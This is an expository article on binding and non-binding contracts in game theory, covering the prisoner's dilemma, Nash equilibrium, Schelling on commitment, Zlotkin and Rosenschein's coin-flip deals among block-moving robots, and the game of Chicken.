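# Binding and Non-Binding Contracts Between Agents

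## What makes a contract binding

A contract between agents is an agreement on what each will do, which may depend on chance or later events. An agent is anything that chooses among actions and fares better or worse as a result, such as a person, firm, government, robot, or piece of software. A contract is binding if the parties will carry it out whether or not doing so is in their interest at the time, either because a theorist assumes they will or because something forces them to. It is non-binding if each party remains free to break it. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have distinguished binding from non-binding agreements since about 1950.

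The difference between binding and non-binding contracts matters because many useful agreements require someone to do something that is no longer in their interest when the time comes. A borrower has to repay a loan after spending the money. Two people who agree to settle a matter by tossing a coin both like the arrangement beforehand, but the loser no longer does once the coin lands. The same problem arises with machines. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* develops bargaining rules for machines built by separate, self-interested designers. It includes stability among its goals, meaning that no agent should have an incentive to deviate from the agreed strategies.

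### A promise to post a parcel

Suppose Ann and Bill live in different towns. Each owns an object worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the other, and they agree by letter to swap. On the agreed day, each either posts their object or keeps it, without knowing what the other is doing. If both post, each ends up with an object worth 2, and if both keep, each still has an object worth 1. If only one posts, that person is left with 0 and the other has both objects, worth 3 in total. These numbers are payoffs, which measure how good each result is for a party, all things considered, so an agent facing uncertainty prefers the option with the higher average payoff.

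| | Bill posts (cooperates) | Bill keeps (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann posts (cooperates)** | Ann 2, Bill 2 | Ann 0, Bill 3 |
| **Ann keeps (defects)** | Ann 3, Bill 0 | Ann 1, Bill 1 |

Game theorists call a situation with payoffs in this order a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker made up the example for a seminar while on leave at Stanford in the spring of 1950. He had a room in the psychology department, and a psychologist had asked what he was working on and invited him to speak about it.

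If Bill posts his parcel, Ann gets 2 by posting hers and 3 by keeping it. If Bill keeps his, she gets 0 by posting and 1 by keeping. Ann does better by 1 if she keeps her parcel, whatever Bill does. Bill is in the same position, so both keep their parcels and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each if both had posted.

If Ann and Bill sign a promise to post their parcels but can break it without penalty, the payoffs in the table stay the same, and Ann still does better by 1 if she keeps her parcel. This is true even if she is certain that Bill will post his, because by keeping hers she would end up with both objects.

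Then suppose that neither can break the promise once both have signed. The only choice left is whether to sign. If Bill signs, Ann gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing. If Bill refuses, they play the game in the table without a binding promise and get 1 each, whether or not Ann signs. She can only gain by signing, and so can he. The wording of the promise is the same in both cases, but Ann and Bill have different options on the appointed day.

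The general idea behind this reasoning is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined it as a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each player's strategy gives that player the highest payoff available while the strategies of the others stay fixed. Write *pᵢ(s)* for what player *i* gets when the players use the combination *s*, and *pᵢ(s; rᵢ)* for what *i* gets after switching, alone, to the strategy *rᵢ*. Then *s* is an equilibrium if

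*pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s; rᵢ)* for every player *i* and every alternative *rᵢ*.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one such point, provided the players may randomise. In the parcel game, it is not an equilibrium for both players to post, since either could switch and get 3 instead of 2. Nor is it an equilibrium for only one to post, since that player could switch and get 1 instead of 0. It is an equilibrium for both to keep, since a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. Randomising adds no other equilibrium, because posting is a dominated strategy, one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and no equilibrium can contain a dominated strategy.

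A non-binding contract is self-enforcing if no party gains by breaking it as long as the others keep it. The promise to swap is not self-enforcing, but a promise that both will keep their own parcels would be. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) argues that agreements need this property when no outside mechanism enforces them.

He also warns that some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody should believe. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a man on somebody's doorstep demands $10 and threatens to stab himself if he is refused. Suppose the householder is sure that he means it, and pays. Neither gains by changing course alone, because paying is the householder's best response to the threat and the man gets his $10 without having to carry it out. But if the householder did refuse, the man would have no reason to stab himself. So anyone checking whether a contract enforces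 itself also has to look at situations the parties expect never to arise.

Deciding whether to enter a contract is different from deciding whether to keep it. A contract is individually rational if each party gets at least as much with it as without it. The swap meets this condition because each party gets 2 with it and 1 without it. At the post office, though, Ann compares the 2 she gets by keeping the contract with the 3 she gets by breaking it. Saying that she wants to break it means only that she would get more by doing so, and the same can be said of a program that has no feelings about it.

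### Signing, the flip and performance

Suppose the carrier has room for only one parcel, so Ann and Bill cannot swap. They can still gain from a coin-flip deal, which is any deal in which an observed random draw decides who does what or whose goal the parties achieve. In this case, they toss a coin, and the loser posts an object to the winner.

Three moments now need separating.

At signing, each agent has an even chance of getting 3 or 0, an average of 1.5, compared with 1 for doing nothing, so the deal is individually rational before the flip. After the flip, it is no longer individually rational for the loser, who gets 0 under the deal and 1 without it. The same is true at performance. The winner has nothing to do and never wants to leave the deal.

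Ann, in the swap, and the loser of the coin toss are both tempted to break their deals, but they want different things. Ann wants Bill to keep the swap while she breaks it, and cancelling it would leave her with 1. The loser of the toss would be glad to see the whole deal void. A right for both parties to cancel until the parcels leave would therefore do no harm in the swap, because using it would turn a prospective 2 into a 1. Some other device would still have to make sure that the parcels go. If the parties to the coin-flip deal had the same right, whoever lost would use it every time. Both can foresee this at signing, so the deal would be worth no more to them than staying at home. A coin-flip deal therefore needs something already in force when the coin lands.

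The three moments need not come in this order for every party, and only a party that has yet to perform can back out. A householder pays an insurance premium before chance determines whether the house burns down. After a year without a fire, the householder might want the money back but has nothing left to withhold. The insurer has to perform after a fire, when paying is a pure loss.

### Cooperative and non-cooperative games

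John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory as a tool for economists with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. According to Kuhn and colleagues, half of that book deals with players who form coalitions, make side payments and reach binding agreements. Nash, then a doctoral student under Tucker at Princeton, took the opposite approach. In the theory he published between 1950 and 1953, a non-cooperative game is one in which each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". A cooperative game also has players, strategies and payoffs, but the players may talk and form coalitions. Nash's definition of it relies heavily on an umpire, mentioned only once, who enforces what the players agree.

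John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash, restated the division between cooperative and non-cooperative games at a seminar that Kuhn and colleagues held in December 1994. He defined cooperative games as those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, and so can commit themselves fully to particular strategies. In non-cooperative games they can't. Harsanyi dropped Nash's ban on communication as needlessly restrictive, arguing that talk is no real help in reaching a cooperative outcome if the players can't enforce what they say.

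Talk alone does not make a contract binding. Ann and Bill may write to each other for years without changing the payoff table. But talk can still be useful without enforcement in games with several equilibria, such as Chicken, where a conversation or a coin toss that everyone can see may help the players settle on one of them. Talk is useless when the outcome the players would like to promise each other is not an equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

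The names are slightly misleading. Players of a non-cooperative game may well cooperate in the everyday sense. "Non-cooperative" means only that nobody outside the game will force them to.

Nash also wanted to connect the two theories. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described two ways to solve games with binding agreements. The first is to state general properties that a reasonable solution should have and deduce that only one outcome has them all. The second is to model the negotiation itself, offer by offer, as a non-cooperative game. Game theorists now call the second approach Nash's programme. Nash (1953), under the same title, extended an earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which threats play a part. Harsanyi recalled that for some twenty years game theorists had treated cooperative and non-cooperative theory as virtually separate disciplines and put most of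 their effort into cooperative solutions. He said the programme was one reason why interest moved to non-cooperative models in the decade after 1970.

The programme's models of bargaining can show which agreement two parties will reach, but they don't explain why anyone carries it out unless the choice to perform it is also a move in the model.

### The power to bind oneself

Thomas Schelling, an economist writing about wage talks, tariffs and military threats, held that being able to bind oneself is often a greater advantage than staying free.

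In his best-known illustration, a seller knows that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000 for the house, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather go without the house. Any forfeit above $4,000 would have the same effect. Once the buyer shows the seller the bet, the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer wins the bargain by making himself worse off at every higher price.

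Schelling himself noted the weakness in this arrangement. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party collects nothing if the sale goes through at that price, so a modest sum is attractive. The commitment is therefore only as firm as the third party is hard to reach or persuade. Many contracts that look binding have the same defect, because the other party may agree to release the person who is bound.

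A promise, in Schelling's use of the word, is a commitment to the other side, and the parties need one "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". He noted that the legal privileges of a corporation include the right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or finding customers. The right looks like a liability once someone sues, but the company needed it to do business in the first place. Someone who agrees to settle a matter by coin toss and loses is in much the same position, because the other side would not have made the agreement if the loser could not be held to it.

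People who can't make binding promises can lose a great deal. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go and a prisoner who would swear never to inform on him. Both would gain from the deal, but they can't make it because the prisoner would have no reason to keep silent once he was free. Schelling suggested that the prisoner might confess to something he could be blackmailed for, or commit such an act in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked.

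How many parties have to be bound depends on the order of moves, as in one game in Schelling's essay that is effectively a prisoner's dilemma. If Ann has to post first, she needs to know that Bill will post in return, so it is enough that Bill can bind himself to do so. Both then post, and each has 2. If they move at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises. Bill's promise must depend on Ann posting too. If he binds himself to post whatever she does, she keeps her parcel and takes his, and he is left with 0. Being able to make binding promises can also expose a person to pressure. Schelling's example is the secret ballot, which makes it harder for voters to sell their votes but also protects them from anyone who might bully them into promising one.

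### What can make a party perform

A party may perform a contract because it is designed so that it cannot do otherwise. Zlotkin and Rosenschein observe that a computer fits game theory's model of a player, who adopts rules of behaviour before play and then follows them throughout, better than a human does. The designer can still build a different machine, so they wanted strategies that no designer would gain by replacing. An outside enforcer may also compel performance, as with legal contracts, the usual example and the one that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives of binding agreements. A penalty may make breach, the failure to do what the contract requires, worse for a party than performance. In the parcel game, breach brings exactly 1 more than performance whatever the other party does, so any fine above 1 is enough, and the same fine would hold the loser of the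 coin toss to the agreement. Finally, the parties may expect to deal with each other again and value those later dealings more than what they could gain by cheating now, which Schelling thought was the only thing sustaining many agreements.

Each of these supports can fail for one party and hold for another. A fine does not deter a contractor with no assets, and reputation matters little to someone who is about to leave town. Courts, fines and reputations also work only if somebody notices the breach, which is hard when a party has promised, for example, to make an effort. The supports differ in timing too. A fine owed only for failing to deliver does not stop a party from lawfully cancelling as soon as the coin has landed. How binding a contract between agents is therefore depends on who wants to leave it, when, and what stops them.

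## Coin-flip deals between robots that move blocks

In the early 1980s, researchers who built groups of cooperating programs nearly always assumed the programs had the same goal, or at least goals that did not clash. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) called this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it. They had in mind machines such as automated secretaries, each arranging a meeting to suit its own employer, or autonomous vehicles from two allied armies that meet on a battlefield with different orders.

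Binding promises let these agents cooperate. Each agent submits a list of the outcomes it would accept, along with the move it will make if there is no agreement. Any outcome on every list becomes part of the deal. If there are several, a fair arbiter picks one, and the agents are "all compelled" to carry out their parts.

In Ann and Bill's parcel swap, for example, Ann can safely list the outcome she likes best, in which Bill posts and she keeps. She leaves out the outcome in which only she posts. Bill makes the same choices, so their favourites never match. Neither needs to list the outcome in which both keep, because both prefer the one in which both post. Ann can work out that Bill will never agree to her favourite, so she can safely add the outcome in which both post. Bill can work out the same, so that outcome is on both lists and they are bound to it. Rosenschein and Genesereth proved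 that agents who reason this way, and know the others do too, always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

The arbiter's choice was also an early form of coin-flip deal. In the game of Chicken, each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's version, each player gets 3 if both give way. If only one does, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5. If both players list only the outcome in which both give way, each gets 3. If both list all three outcomes in which at least one gives way, the arbiter picks one at random and each player gets about 3.33 on average.

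But an agent that expects the other to accept the low payoffs has a reason to list only the outcome that gives it 5. If both do this, they have no deal. To solve this, Rosenschein and Genesereth let agents offer several outcomes as a package. The other side must match the package exactly, and a random draw then picks the outcome. The exact-match rule stops an agent from picking out its favourite before the draw, but only the binding promise stops it from doing so afterwards.

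### Letters shared by lot

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, made the random draw part of the contract. They imagined two postmen who each have letters to deliver and must then return to the post office. Walking a metre costs 1, carrying letters costs nothing, and the postmen may exchange letters before they set out.

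The coin was first used as a tie-breaker. If each postman has one letter for the same address, one of them should take both, but their positions are identical, so neither has a reason to volunteer. Zlotkin and Rosenschein then let the agents propose lotteries, called mixed deals, from the start. The agents agree on how to divide the work into two shares, and a weighted coin decides who does which. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that the postmen can always do as well, on average, with a mixed deal in which one of them delivers everything and the other stays at the post office.

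In one example, the post office stands on a ring of streets 8 metres round. Postman A has letters for two addresses and postman B has one for the far side of the ring. Each would walk 8 metres to deliver his own letters, and either could deliver all three on the same walk. They toss a fair coin to decide who delivers everything, which saves each of them 4 metres on average. The loser walks 8 metres, as he would have without the deal. Leaving the other man's letters behind would not shorten his walk, so he has no reason to break the agreement.

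If A had only one letter, for an address 3 metres away, he could deliver it alone by walking 6 metres. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's bargaining rule gives both agents the same average saving, so A would now go round the ring with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. A would walk 3 metres on average instead of 6, and B 5 instead of 8. But if A loses the coin flip, he has to walk 8 metres, and he could save 2 by leaving B's letter at the post office. A coin-flip deal therefore gives the loser a reason to break it only if his share is more work than his best alternative.

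In the 1989 paper, a postman might lie by misreporting his letters or by promising to deliver a letter and then not doing it. Most of the paper's analysis of lying concerns misreported letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that broken promises were impossible because each agent can check whether the other has done what it promised. But an agent that finds a letter undelivered still needs some way to get it delivered. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, addressed this by having the agents negotiate first and then carry out the whole plan, which they cannot depart from because an outside party can enforce their public agreements.

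### Blocks, roles and worth

Robots that share a table can get in each other's way, unlike postmen. Zlotkin and Rosenschein described such settings as state oriented domains, which consist of the possible states of the world, the agents, the joint plans they can carry out, and the cost to each agent of its role in each plan. An agent's goal is the set of final states it would accept.

Their standard example is a table with a limited number of slots, on which robots stack blocks. A robot can hold one block at a time, and picking up or putting down a block costs 1. Two robots can do some jobs in far fewer operations than one. To reverse a stack of two blocks, one robot must set both aside and then rebuild the stack, which takes eight operations. Two robots can each lift one block and put them back in the opposite order, which takes four operations, two each.

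The worth of a goal is the most work an agent is willing to do to achieve it. An agent's payoff from a deal is the worth of its goal, if the deal achieves it, minus the work the agent does. Zlotkin and Rosenschein at first measured payoffs against the work the agent would have done if it were alone in the world. That baseline made agents refuse any deal in which they did more work than they would have alone, even when the goal was worth the extra work and the other agent would be there with or without a deal.

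They made several further assumptions. Agents maximise their average payoff, so one would prefer a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50. Both agents can perform every role at the same cost, and designers can express both agents' payoffs in common units. Agents can't pay each other. Each negotiation is independent, so an agent can't make promises about later ones or expect its present conduct to affect them. Designers build their agents to keep public commitments, which others can monitor and, if necessary, enforce.

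The agents have no money to compensate whoever takes the harder role, so they flip a coin to assign the roles. Suppose they can reach one acceptable state through roles that take 6 and 3 units of work, or another through two roles that take 5 each. The first takes less work in total, but neither agent wants the 6-unit role. If a coin decides who gets it, each agent expects to do 4.5 units, which is better than 5. Without the coin, the agent with the harder role would need some other compensation, such as a promise of future help. Zlotkin and Rosenschein set such promises aside because the agents would have to judge when to believe them, and an agent with unlimited credit could keep settling old promises with new ones.

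Payments and reputation might have kept the loser of a coin toss in the deal, but both were ruled out, which left only the assumption of binding commitments.

### Four kinds of deal

Zlotkin and Rosenschein defined four types of deal. In the formulas below, *wᵢ* is the worth of agent *i*'s goal, *cᵢ(J)* is the cost of its role in the joint plan *J*, and *k* is the other agent. If a coin flip decides which agent achieves its goal, *qᵢ* is the probability that *i* wins.

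| Deal | What the agents do | Average payoff to agent *i* |
|---|---|---|
| **Pure** | Carry out a joint plan *J* that achieves both goals | *wᵢ − cᵢ(J)* |
| **Mixed** | Carry out such a plan, with the roles as written with probability *p* and swapped with probability 1 − *p* | *wᵢ − [p cᵢ(J) + (1 − p) cₖ(J)]* |
| **Semi-cooperative** | Work together to reach an intermediate state *t*, then flip a coin; the winner goes on alone to its own goal | *qᵢ[wᵢ − cᵢ(t → Gᵢ)] − cᵢ(J)* |
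| **Multi-plan** | Flip a coin to choose between plan *δ₁*, which achieves agent 1's goal, and plan *δ₂*, which achieves agent 2's; both then work on the chosen plan | *qᵢ[wᵢ − cᵢ(δᵢ)] − (1 − qᵢ)cᵢ(δₖ)* |

In the third formula, *cᵢ(t → Gᵢ)* is agent *i*'s cost of getting from the intermediate state to its goal alone. Both agents do their share of the joint work whoever wins, so *cᵢ(J)* is not multiplied by the probability of winning. The third and fourth formulas apply when the goals conflict. If the winner's final state also achieves the loser's goal, the loser's payoff includes the worth of that goal as well.

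Each type of deal is a special case of the next. A pure deal is a mixed deal with a coin that always lands the same way. A mixed deal is a semi-cooperative deal in which the shared plan already achieves both goals, so the winner of the later flip has nothing left to do. A semi-cooperative deal is a multi-plan deal in which both plans begin with the same shared work and the loser has no tasks after the flip. Agents that can bind themselves therefore lose nothing by considering the more general types, and sometimes gain.

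The two agents still have to choose among the available deals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted negotiation rules that would lead to the deal with the largest product of the agents' payoffs. Nash had shown that, in the bargaining problems he studied, this is the only solution that meets a short list of fairness conditions, one of which is that two parties in identical positions should get the same payoff.

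In a conflict, where the agents cannot both have what they want at a price they will pay, the product rule leads to a fair coin. Suppose that one robot wants the white block on the black one and the other wants the black block on the white one. They agree to flip a coin, after which the winner works alone. If agent 1 wins with probability *p*, its average payoff is *p(w₁ − c₁)* and agent 2's is *(1 − p)(w₂ − c₂)*, where *c₁* and *c₂* are the costs of working alone. The product is

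*p(1 − p)(w₁ − c₁)(w₂ − c₂)*.

The last two factors do not depend on *p*, so the product is largest when *p(1 − p)* is largest, at *p* = 1/2, however much more one agent cares about winning than the other. If winning is worth 10 to one agent and 2 to the other, a fair coin gives them averages of 5 and 1, a total of 6, while letting the first agent win would give a total of 10. If the agents could use money, the first could win and compensate the second.

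The coin is no use if the blocks already stand as one agent wants them. That agent simply lets the negotiation fail.

### Three deals before and after the flip

The first example is a mixed deal. A white block is in slot 1, a black block is in slot 2 and two grey blocks are in slot 3. Agent 1 wants the white block in slot 2 but not directly on the table, and agent 2 wants the black block in slot 1 but not directly on the table. Alone, either agent could reach its goal in two operations by putting its own block on top of the other's. To satisfy both, they have to put a grey block under each coloured block. One agent lifts a coloured block, holds it while the other agent moves the remaining three blocks, and then puts it down. The first role takes two operations and the second takes six.

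The goal is worth 3 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2. Their worths add up to 9 and the work costs 8, so they have 1 to share, and the product rule gives each an average of 1/2. To arrive at this, the coin gives agent 1 the cheap role with probability 7/8:

- Agent 1 expects 3 − (7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 6) = 1/2.
- Agent 2 expects 6 − (1/8 × 2 + 7/8 × 6) = 1/2.

After the flip, agent 1 gets 1 if it has the easier role and −3 if it has the harder one. Agent 2 gets 4 with the easier role and 0 with the harder one. Only agent 1 ever has a reason to stop work, and only when it draws the harder role, which happens one time in eight. Agent 2's entire gain comes from those cases, because it then has the easier role. If agent 1 stops whenever it draws the harder role, and both then get 0, agent 1's average rises from 1/2 to 7/8 and agent 2's falls to 0.

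Semi-cooperative deals grew out of a theory for agents whose goals may conflict. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1990) developed it in *Negotiation and Conflict Resolution in Non-Cooperative Domains* and showed that such agents may still gain by cooperating up to a certain point. In the example from their later paper, one robot wants the block in slot 2 moved to slot 3, and the other wants it in slot 1. Both also want the stack of two blocks in slot 4 reversed. Each robot's full goal is worth 12. A robot working alone would spend 8 on the stack and 2 on the single block, for a total of 10. If they flip a coin at the start and the winner achieves its full goal alone, each robot's expected gain is 1/2 × (12 − 10) = 1.

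The agents do better if they first reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, and then flip a coin for the single block. Each agent's average payoff is then 3, not the 4 that Zlotkin and Rosenschein gave. Their calculation, 1/2 × (12 − 2 − 2), subtracts the cost of the shared work only if the agent wins. Their own definition subtracts it whether or not the agent wins, which gives 1/2 × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3. Their figures of 1 and 2 for the same example with worths of 8 and 10 agree with the definition.

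The winner ends with 8 and the loser with −2. The loser has already done all its work under the deal, so it cannot gain by stopping. But it is standing beside a block it could move to its preferred slot, at a cost of 2, to achieve a goal worth 12. The deal requires it to leave the block alone. Even after the winner has moved the block, the loser could move it again.

The third example is a multi-plan deal. One robot wants the stack in slot 3 reversed and the stack in slot 2 left as it is, and the other wants the opposite. Each goal is worth 10 and would cost 8 to achieve alone. The robots have no shared work to do before the flip, so the best a semi-cooperative deal can offer is a coin toss followed by solo work, with an average of 1/2 × (10 − 8) = 1. But if both commit to helping the winner, reversing the chosen stack costs them only 2 each. The winner gets 8, the loser gets −2, and the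 average is 3. This is more than the 2 that either would get alone, so each benefits from the other's presence even though their goals have nothing in common.

The loser in this case has to do 2 units of work toward a goal that is worth nothing to it. If it stops, the winner can still do the job alone and gain a utility of 2. Without enforcement, the deal therefore becomes just a coin toss, after which the winner works alone, as long as the loser doesn't interfere.

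| | Mixed deal (agent 1) | Semi-cooperative deal | Multi-plan deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average before the flip** | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Payoff after a good draw** | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| **Payoff after a bad draw** | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| **What the loser must do** | Six operations | Leave a block alone | Two operations for the other agent |
| **Gain from stopping work** | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Gain from pursuing its own goal, if unopposed** | 4 | 10 | 4 |

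The losers of the semi-cooperative and multi-plan deals both end with −2, but an enforcer would have to keep the semi-cooperative loser away from a block and make the multi-plan loser work. The semi-cooperative loser is also much more tempted to break the deal, because the agents have already done most of the job and the last step takes little work. It might still hold back if it expected the winner to fight over the block and expected to lose more in the fight than the goal is worth. The coin would then help settle which agent gives way, as it can in the game of Chicken.

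### Which deals survive the draw

Suppose that either agent can call off a mixed deal once the coin has landed, and that both then get 0. An agent that draws the dearer role gets its worth minus the cost of that role. It stays only if this is at least 0. If the coin could give either role to either agent, the deal survives every draw only if

*wᵢ ≥* the cost of the dearer role, for both agents.

The condition does not depend on the coin's weighting. A lower chance of losing the flip makes an agent more willing to sign the deal, but no more willing to carry it out after losing.

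Binding deals require much less. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that agents can find an acceptable mixed deal if their two worths together cover the total cost of the plan and the smaller worth covers the cost of the cheaper role. The second condition is necessary because no lottery can bring an agent's average cost below that of the cheaper role. For roles costing 2 and 6, the worths have to add up to at least 8, and each has to be at least 2. Without enforcement, each worth has to be at least 6 for both agents to carry out whichever role they draw.

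Fixing the roles in advance can make some deals possible without enforcement. With worths of 3 and 6, agent 2 could take the costlier role every time. Agent 1 would get 1 and agent 2 would get 0, so neither would gain by leaving. The total is the same as in the binding lottery, but agent 1 gets all of it. With worths of 4 and 5, fixed roles don't help, because neither agent would accept the role that costs 6. A binding lottery would still give each an average of 1/2, but without enforcement, whoever draws the costlier role leaves and there is no deal.

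For a rough estimate of the loss, suppose each worth is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 8. Binding deals are then possible in seven cases out of nine. Without enforcement, fixed roles work in five cases out of nine, and a lottery that could give either role to either agent works in only one.

These figures would be lower if leaving were more attractive. An agent stays only if its payoff in the more costly role is at least what it could get by leaving. A postman who leaves can still deliver his own letters, so his share of the deal must not cost him more than delivering them would. If agent 1 in the blocks example could leave the deal and put the white block on the black one unopposed, it would get 1. Agent 2 could get 4 in the same way. Neither would then accept a role that cost more than 2, so both would refuse the role that costs 6.

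Semi-cooperative deals do worse on this test. An agent can expect to gain from such a deal only if its goal is worth more than the cost of the last step, since otherwise even winning the flip would bring it nothing. But then it would also gain by taking that step after losing. So if the loser can take the last step unopposed, it has a reason to break any semi-cooperative deal that was worth signing.

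A multi-plan deal in which the loser does any work fails more directly, at least when the winner's goal is worth nothing to the loser, because the loser would then be working for no benefit. The two deal types that Zlotkin and Rosenschein added to deal with conflict therefore depend most on enforcement.

A designer applying these tests would need to know the agents' true worths, but the bargaining rule gives agents a reason to understate them. In the mixed deal, the agent that cared less about its goal got the easier role most of the time. Suppose agent 1's goal was really worth 6 and it claimed 3. It would get the same coin as before and expect 3.5, instead of the 2 that an honest declaration would bring. If it then drew the harder role, it would get exactly 0 and have no reason to stop work, whereas an honest agent whose goal was worth 3 would stop. Declared worths can therefore make a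 deal look more fragile than it is.

### What a designer can do without an enforcer

The agents can choose a plan with more equal roles, even if it takes more total work. Suppose the goal is worth 5.5 to each agent, and they can choose between roles of 6 and 3 and roles of 5 and 5. A lottery over the unequal roles gives each agent an average gain of 1, but the loser gets −0.5 and would rather leave. The equal roles give each agent 0.5 for certain. By choosing them, the agents give up half of their expected gain but no longer need anyone to enforce the deal.

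Another is to break up a large lottery. Zlotkin and Rosenschein described a bigger job of five identical block rearrangements, each with one role costing 2 and another costing 6, plus two stacks that both agents want reversed. Each agent's goal is worth 26, which is also what it would cost to achieve alone. The agents reverse the two stacks together, at a cost of 4 to each agent, and have to divide the roles in the five rearrangements. Each agent's average total cost is 24, so each expects a payoff of 2.

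The agents could toss one coin to decide who takes the harder role in all five rearrangements. The loser would then do 34 units of work and end with a utility of −8, while the winner would end with 12, so the loser would always have a reason to leave. If they instead toss a separate coin for each rearrangement before starting, an agent ends up below 0 only if it draws the harder role at least four times. Each agent has a 3/16 chance of this, so the chance that one of them has a reason to leave falls to 3/8.

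Better still, they could give each agent two of the harder roles and toss a coin only for the fifth. The loser would do 26 units of work and gain 0, and the winner would do 22 and gain 4. The average gain is still 2, and neither agent would benefit from leaving when the coin is tossed. They should also do the two shared stacks last, because once those are done, either agent could complete its own goal alone with only 10 units of work.

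Zlotkin and Rosenschein used the same example to show what agents can gain by taking a larger risk if their deals are binding. The agents reverse the two stacks together and then toss a coin for everything else. The winner spends another 10 and ends with 12, while the loser ends with −4. The average is 4, twice what they can expect from any arrangement that achieves both goals. But the loser could spend 10 to achieve a goal worth 26, so without enforcement the deal would break down and the agents would expect only half as much.

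Zlotkin and Rosenschein gave a more familiar example, in which two neighbours take their children to school. They could toss a coin every morning to decide who drives, or one could drive on even days and the other on odd days. A parent who loses a daily toss has to make only one trip, which is much easier to accept than losing a toss that settles the whole year. The designers of a negotiation system can also forbid coin-toss deals. This removes the problem of the unwilling loser, but it also rules out any agreement that only a lottery makes possible, such as the one between agents with worths of 4 and 5.

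A designer might instead add a penalty for breach. If the agent is certain to be caught, the penalty would have to exceed the loser's gain from leaving, which is at most 4 in the mixed and multi-plan examples and 10 in the semi-cooperative one. The penalty could be money or any other loss that the agent's designer cares about.

### Compliance by assumption

Zlotkin and Rosenschein explicitly assumed that an agent would keep its side of the deal however the coin landed, even when doing so was "no longer rational".

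Zlotkin and Rosenschein criticised research on social laws for machines, in which agents obey rules because their designers built them to. They objected that an agent might do better by breaking the rules while everyone else obeyed. Their objection also applies to coin-flip deals, since the loser of the toss might do better by breaking the deal. They required bargaining strategies to be stable, but they did not apply the same test to what happens after the toss.

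They had a reasonable defence. Nobody else can inspect the bargaining strategy inside a machine, so its designer needs an incentive to choose the right one. A promise to move a block is public, and everyone can see whether the robot has moved it. They also noted that a strategy that is best at the start of a game may not remain so later. In such cases, they were willing to add rules that kept agents to it, such as a penalty for breaking a public commitment. The defence works if somebody can watch the table and impose the penalty, but their theory does not include such a party or account for the resources it would need.

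Zlotkin and Rosenschein also knew that some coin-flip contracts need no enforcement. In a correlated equilibrium, each agent does best to follow its random recommendation if the others follow theirs. But they cited a result from the game theorist Roger Myerson that when everyone can see the draw, as in their own deals, such a contract enforces itself only if every outcome it might select is already a Nash equilibrium of the original game. They left the design of negotiation rules based on self-enforcing contracts to future research.

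The choice between binding and non-binding contracts also arises in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022), which describes a simulator in which regions of the world negotiate over climate policy. In its basic version, an agreement limits the actions a region can choose, so the region cannot break it. The paper acknowledges that this is not very realistic. It suggests that regions could instead be able to break agreements, but would score how well others have complied and use those scores to decide whom to deal with later. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's robots could not have done this, because each of their negotiations was independent of the others.

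## Coin flips that need no enforcement: the game of Chicken

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's robots needed an enforcer because the loser of a toss could often do better by breaking the deal. In the game of Chicken, a coin-flip deal can leave the loser with no such reason. Suppose Ann and Bill are driving towards each other on a narrow road. Each can yield, by moving over, or hold firm, by staying in the middle. They choose at the same moment, with these payoffs:

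| | Bill yields | Bill holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann yields** | Ann 6, Bill 6 | Ann 2, Bill 7 |
| **Ann holds firm** | Ann 7, Bill 2 | Ann 0, Bill 0 |

If Bill holds firm, Ann gets 2 by yielding and 0 by crashing into him, so she yields. If Bill yields, she gets 6 by yielding and 7 by holding firm, so she holds firm. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which neither driver randomises, and in each of them one driver yields and the other holds firm. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain 1 by holding firm instead.

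In a third equilibrium, each driver yields with probability 2/3. Ann then gets 14/3 on average whether she yields (2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2) or holds firm (2/3 × 7), so she can't gain by changing her odds, and neither can Bill. They both hold firm and crash one time in nine.

### With a binding contract

If Ann and Bill can bind themselves, they agree to both yield and get 6 each. No lottery could give both of them more, because their payoffs add up to 12 when both yield, 9 when one does and 0 when neither does.

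Binding contracts can also support much less equal deals. Narahari's lecture notes *Correlated Strategies and Correlated Equilibrium* (2012) show that players can reach any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets at least its security level. This is the most a player can be sure of getting whatever the others do, and for Ann and Bill it is 2. The contract also has to say what the signers will do if somebody refuses to sign. If they promise to hold the refuser to its security level, nobody gains by refusing alone.

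Such contracts may be unavailable because breaches go unseen or sanctions are weak. Narahari gives another reason: they may require players to give up rights that they cannot sign away.

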